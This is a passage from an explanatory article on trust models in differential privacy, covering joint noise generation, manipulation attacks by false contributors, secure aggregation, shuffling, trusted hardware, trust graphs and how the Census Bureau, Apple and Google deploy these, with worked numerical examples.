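Larger shares do nothing about a contributor who sends an absurd number. Dwork and colleagues point out that one malicious participant could add an outrageous amount of noise and ruin the result. Their main protocol therefore has the participants generate the noise jointly:

1. Each participant splits their value into secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing individually, and gives one piece to each of the others.
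2. The group checks that every hidden value is allowed, without reconstructing it. For a yes-or-no value x, it tests whether x² = x, which holds only for 0 and 1.
3. Each participant secretly shares a random bit. The group then flips some of the bits according to public coin tosses, so nobody can bias the noise by choosing a convenient bit. Each bit counts as +1 or −1.
4. Each participant adds up all the pieces they hold, and the group reconstructs only the noisy total.

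The protocol works if fewer than a third of the participants misbehave. Those who misbehave know their own coins, so the honest coins must provide enough noise by themselves. By the paper's bound, achieving ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires about 780 honest coins, or 1,200 in total. Half the sum of all 1,200 coins has a standard deviation of 17, which adds noise of 0.0017 to the average of 10,000 numbers. That is more than three times the noise needed for the same privacy guarantee with a normal distribution, and Dwork and colleagues attribute the excess partly to slack in their analysis.

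### Contributors who send false records

A contributor can also lie. If a trusted database limits every record to the range from 0 to 1, m liars can move the average of n records by at most m/n, with or without privacy. Under local privacy they can move it much further, because the database has to magnify the weak signal in each message.

In the one-bit protocol at ε = 1, this magnification makes a single 1 count as 1.58. If 100 of the 10,000 people always send 1, they raise the estimate by about 0.013. If they lied about their numbers but followed the protocol, they would raise it by 0.007. At ε = 0.1, a single 1 counts as 10.5, and the same 100 people raise the estimate by 0.10, a third of the true value.

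Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that every one-round local protocol has this weakness. Their proof uses the fact that any ε-private way of reporting one bit is equivalent to randomised response followed by some processing of the answer. An attack on randomised response therefore works on all of them. The attacker picks m users at random and makes them all answer +1. Whatever the database computes, it can't reliably tell an evenly divided population under this attack from an honest population whose average is shifted by an amount of order

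(1/ε)(m/n + 1/√n).

The second part is the ordinary error of local privacy, so the attack becomes the larger source of error once m exceeds about √n. In the example that is 100 people, and their shift of 0.013 is slightly more than the usual error of 0.011.

Users can distort the results more when records have many possible values. Suppose the database is used to estimate how often people type each of d words. Cheu and colleagues showed that m of the n users can distort the estimated frequencies by about m√d/(εn), up to a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, around 1% of the users could make the results meaningless, ignoring constants. For the average gradients used in training a model, the distortion is only about m/(εn), so making them meaningless takes a fraction of users of order ε.

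Attackers' influence also depends on the protocol. Some popular protocols that are as accurate as possible when users are honest give attackers far more influence than necessary, and the most robust protocols let each person send only one bit. Full Gaussian noise is vulnerable because honest messages with noise of 4.84 sometimes reach 20. The database therefore can't reject a message of 20, and 100 people who all send it raise the average by 0.2.

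Noise shares do much better, which is one advantage of their weaker privacy. Honest messages almost always lie between −0.2 and 1.2, so if the database trims every message to that range, 100 liars can cause a shift of at most 0.009.

Cheu and colleagues recommend either enforcing correct randomisation, for instance by having devices prove which software they run, or using cryptography to imitate a trusted database.

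### Secure aggregation

The database needs only the total of the 10,000 messages to compute the average. Ordinary federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send back model updates, ignores this, and NIST notes that the aggregator receives every individual update. Secure aggregation delivers the total alone. One simple version uses two servers run by different organisations:

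1. Ana adds her noise share and writes the result in thousandths, so 0.569 becomes 569.
2. She picks a random number between 0 and 99,999,999, say 73,120,444, and sends it to server A.
3. She sends server B the number 26,880,125. The two add up to 100,000,569, which is 569 after dropping the 100 million.
4. Each server adds up the numbers it received from all 10,000 people and passes its total to the database.
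5. The database adds the two totals, drops multiples of 100 million again and gets 3,127,000 thousandths, so the average is 0.3127.

Each server receives only a uniformly random number. The database receives a total with the full noise, so Ana's ε against it falls from 300 to 1 with no loss of accuracy. NIST describes a variant without separate servers, in which the participants split their updates among themselves, add up the pieces and reconstruct the new model. In another NIST variant, each participant first adds a little noise, and the combined noise protects the trained model.

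If the two servers combine their data, they recover 0.569 and Ana is back at 300. The other contributors must be trusted too, because a database operator who knows 9,999 messages can subtract them from the total. *Private Data Aggregation on a Budget* describes a protocol that stays secure even when most users are corrupt, as long as they don't collude with the company that collects the data. If they do, it is secure only while their share stays below a limit set in advance. An operator who can register fake accounts can add as many corrupt users as it likes, so someone must control who joins.

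Secure aggregation also prevents the database from trimming absurd messages, because the database no longer sees individual messages. A single contributor who submits 50,000,000 thousandths would make the total useless. The protocol therefore needs a way to check hidden values, such as the test x² = x in *Our Data, Ourselves*.

The servers can also make the noise. In *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026), people split their exact records among several servers, which jointly compute the answer to an analyst's question, generate the noise and reveal only the noisy result. Contributors then can't skip their noise, and nobody has to guess how many will drop out. But if all the servers collude, they obtain the exact value, 0.6. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* also points out that many such protocols are secure only against attackers with limited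 computing power.

### What noise the sums need in regression

For squared loss, the database can train on sums alone. With noise shares on each q and p, it needs the sum of the noisy q·qᵀ matrices and the sum of the noisy p vectors. The theorem of Fukuchi and colleagues covers the model and not these sums, so it doesn't support claiming an ε of 1 against the database when their scheme is combined with secure aggregation.

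The matrix sum can reveal a lot about one contributor. Suppose one feature in the earlier regression with 10,000 contributors is a rare diagnosis, coded as 0 for "no" and 0.32 for "yes". If nobody has the diagnosis, the squares of the noisy values add up to about 2.00, typically varying by 0.03. If only Ana has it, they add up to about 2.10, so anyone who sees the sum can make a good guess about her diagnosis. The published model hides her diagnosis because the shares on p tilt the objective enough to cover the difference.

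To protect the sums themselves, contributors should add noise to the products xxᵀ and yx, as in the one-round local protocol. With 10 features, xxᵀ has 55 distinct entries and yx has 10. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1, replacing one record changes the two sums together by at most √4.5, or 2.12, measuring the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Gaussian mechanism at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 then requires noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 × 2.12, or 10.3, on the diagonal of the matrix and on each entry of the vector. Off the diagonal, where each number appears twice, 7.3 is enough. Each contributor adds noise with a hundredth of these standard deviations, at most 0.103 per number.

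In a region of radius 1, the vector noise then changes the average loss by at most about 0.003 and the matrix noise by at most about 0.002. These changes are smaller than the 0.013 from the tilt in the original scheme, although much of the difference comes from the loose formula that sets the noise there. The noisy matrix may make the loss curve downwards in some direction. A ridge penalty of about 0.005 on the average loss prevents this and adds at most 0.0025 to the loss. Every model computed from the same noisy sums is private by post-processing, so the analyst can try any number of values of Λ without further privacy loss.

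Logistic regression has no such short list of sums. Contributors can instead send noisy gradients through secure aggregation in each round of gradient descent, but the database then receives every round's total, so the privacy accounting has to cover all these totals.

### Shuffling

A shuffler is an intermediary that collects the messages, removes the names, mixes up their order and passes them to the database. In the one-bit protocol, the database then learns only how many people sent a 1.

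This helps because randomised response is largely random. At ε = 1, giving the true answer 73% of the time is equivalent to reporting a fair coin toss 54% of the time and the truth otherwise. With 10,000 people, Ana's bit is hidden among roughly 5,400 coin tosses, and the database can't identify which bits those are.

Vitaly Feldman, Audra McMillan and Kunal Talwar turned this into a general formula in 2020. If each message is private with a local ε₀ and δ = 0, the shuffled list of n messages is (ε, δ)-private with

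ε = ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ)/n) + 8e^ε₀/n)),

as long as ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). With 10,000 people and δ = 0.00001, that limit is 3.9. A local ε₀ of 1 becomes an ε of 0.2. Working backwards, an ε of 1 allows a local ε₀ of about 3.6, at which people tell the truth 97% of the time. The total error of the average is then 0.0053, close to the trusted database's 0.00502 and half of what the same one-bit messages give without a shuffler.

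If the shuffler secretly passes on the names, Ana still has her local privacy guarantee of ε₀ = 3.6. That protection is weak, but the failure is much milder than with secure aggregation. The gain from shuffling also depends on the other contributors, because only the coin tosses of honest contributors hide her bit.

Shuffling adds little privacy to noise shares, whose local ε of 300 is far above the formula's limit. In regression, shuffling removes the name from a row but leaves its features nearly exact, so anyone who knows a few facts about Ana can probably find her row and read the rest.

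### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Ana's phone would first check a signed certificate identifying the program, then encrypt her 0.6 so that only that program could decrypt it. The program would decrypt all 10,000 records, compute their average, add the noise and release 0.3127.

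The protected environment need not see any records. In *Privacy-preserving Data Sharing on Vertically Partitioned Data* (2020), several organisations hold different features of the same people. They compute on encrypted data among themselves and use the protected environment to add the noise.

Ana no longer has to trust the staff of the database, but she has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the program. The operator also has physical possession of the machine, and the technology is a strong defence against outside intruders but a weaker one against a determined owner of the hardware. In October 2025 researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 attached to a server's memory, could extract secrets from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. NIST nevertheless expects the technology to become more important, and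 in 2026 it published a draft report on using such environments to protect the data that AI systems process in the cloud.

### Trust between particular people

People who don't trust the database often trust somebody else with their data. *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) represents this trust as a network that links two people if they are willing to share their data with each other. A protocol satisfies the paper's definition if, for every person, the messages seen by everyone that person doesn't trust are (ε, δ)-private with respect to that person's record, even if those people pool what they have seen.

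If everyone trusts one central party and nobody else, the network of trust corresponds to the model with a trusted database. If nobody trusts anyone else, it corresponds to the local model. Networks between these extremes give intermediate accuracy. Suppose that the 10,000 people are patients of 100 clinics and each trusts only their own clinic. The patients send their numbers to the clinics, and each clinic publishes its total with enough Laplace noise for ε = 1 and δ = 0. The noise in the overall average is then 0.0014, compared with 0.00014 for a single trusted database and 0.014 if each patient added Laplace noise.

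More generally, Ghazi and colleagues choose a set of collectors such that everyone either is a collector or trusts one. The mean squared error is proportional to the number of collectors. They also prove a lower bound on the error that grows with the largest number of people whose circles of trust do not overlap. In the example both numbers are 100, so no protocol can have a much smaller error.

In other networks, splitting the data can require less noise than using collectors. Suppose four people form a ring and each trusts the two next to them. Covering everyone takes at least two collectors, each adding a full dose of noise. Instead, each person can split their number into three random pieces, keep one and give the others to their two neighbours. Everyone then publishes the sum of the pieces they hold plus a third of a dose of noise. An outsider must add up three of these sums to learn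 anything about one person's number, and those three together contain a full dose. The total over all four people contains only four thirds of a dose. In some large networks, splitting reduces the error by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of people.

In tests on nine real networks, including email and social networks, Ghazi and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy could be much smaller than under local privacy. One dishonest neighbour can break the guarantee, so they also define a version that holds with up to t compromised neighbours but requires more noise. Attackers exploited this kind of trust in 2023, when they got into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe and, through a feature that lets customers share data with genetic relatives, obtained information about 6.9 million people.

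For the 10,000 numbers, the arrangements compare as follows. The last column is the error in estimating the wider population's average.

| Arrangement | Whom Ana relies on | ε against the database | ε if they betray her | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise shares with secure aggregation | At least one of the two servers | 1 | 300 | 0.0050 |
| One-bit messages, shuffled | The shuffler | 1 | 3.6 | 0.0053 |
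| Trusted hardware | Chip maker and programmer | 1 | no finite value | 0.0050 |
| 100 clinics | Her own clinic | 1 | no finite value | 0.0052 |
| One-bit messages, sent directly | Nobody | 1 | 1 | 0.011 |

Secure aggregation and shuffling also rely on most of the other contributors being honest. For a simple average, shuffling seems better because it loses little accuracy and its privacy protection weakens less if that trust is misplaced. The comparison is less clear for regression with many features, because each person must send more information under the same local ε₀.

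### How deployments assign trust

The US Census Bureau uses the central model. In 2020 it collected raw answers and added noise to the statistics it published, with a total ε of 19.61 for the files used to redraw electoral districts. People are legally required to answer, so they rely on the law to protect their raw records. Employees who disclose those records face up to five years in prison, but Congress can change the law, as the events of 1943 showed.

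Apple has collected usage statistics from iPhones under local privacy since 2016. Its published settings have allowed one report a day on emoji use at ε = 4. NIST warned in draft guidance that limits that reset every day protect what someone does on a single day, but not repeated habits. By the composition rule, a month of such reports could add up to an ε of 120. In April 2025 Apple described a similar approach for its AI features, in which phones whose owners have opted in send noisy answers about which prompts are popular.

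Google has used several trust arrangements. Its RAPPOR system, published in 2014, collected Chrome statistics under local privacy. In 2023 the company described training a text-selection model for Android in which each device added a share of the noise and secure aggregation hid individual messages. In March 2025 it reported using trusted hardware to find new words typed on its Gboard keyboard. Google also trained VaultGemma, a language model released in September 2025, with differential privacy on data it held itself. The Android and keyboard systems both aim for nearly central accuracy without letting staff see individual records, and neither depends on full local noise.

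NIST's SP 800-226 gives guidance on evaluating claims of differential privacy. The lower layers of the pyramid in its draft cover the threat model, security, access control and exposure during data collection. NIST made the language more precise in the final version of March 2025. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, the final version distinguishes central, local and emerging hybrid models, and stresses encryption and access controls because a breach of the raw data can nullify the guarantee. In a separate explanation of the central model, NIST notes that lack of trust in the data collector is often a main reason for using differential privacy.

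*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) divides the field slightly differently, into central, local and distributed models. A scheme in which people send noise shares straight to the database can look local, because each person adds noise, or distributed, because the noise adds up across people. With 10,000 contributors, an evaluator should treat such a scheme as central, and the database needs the same encryption, access controls and deletion rules as it would if the records carried no noise.
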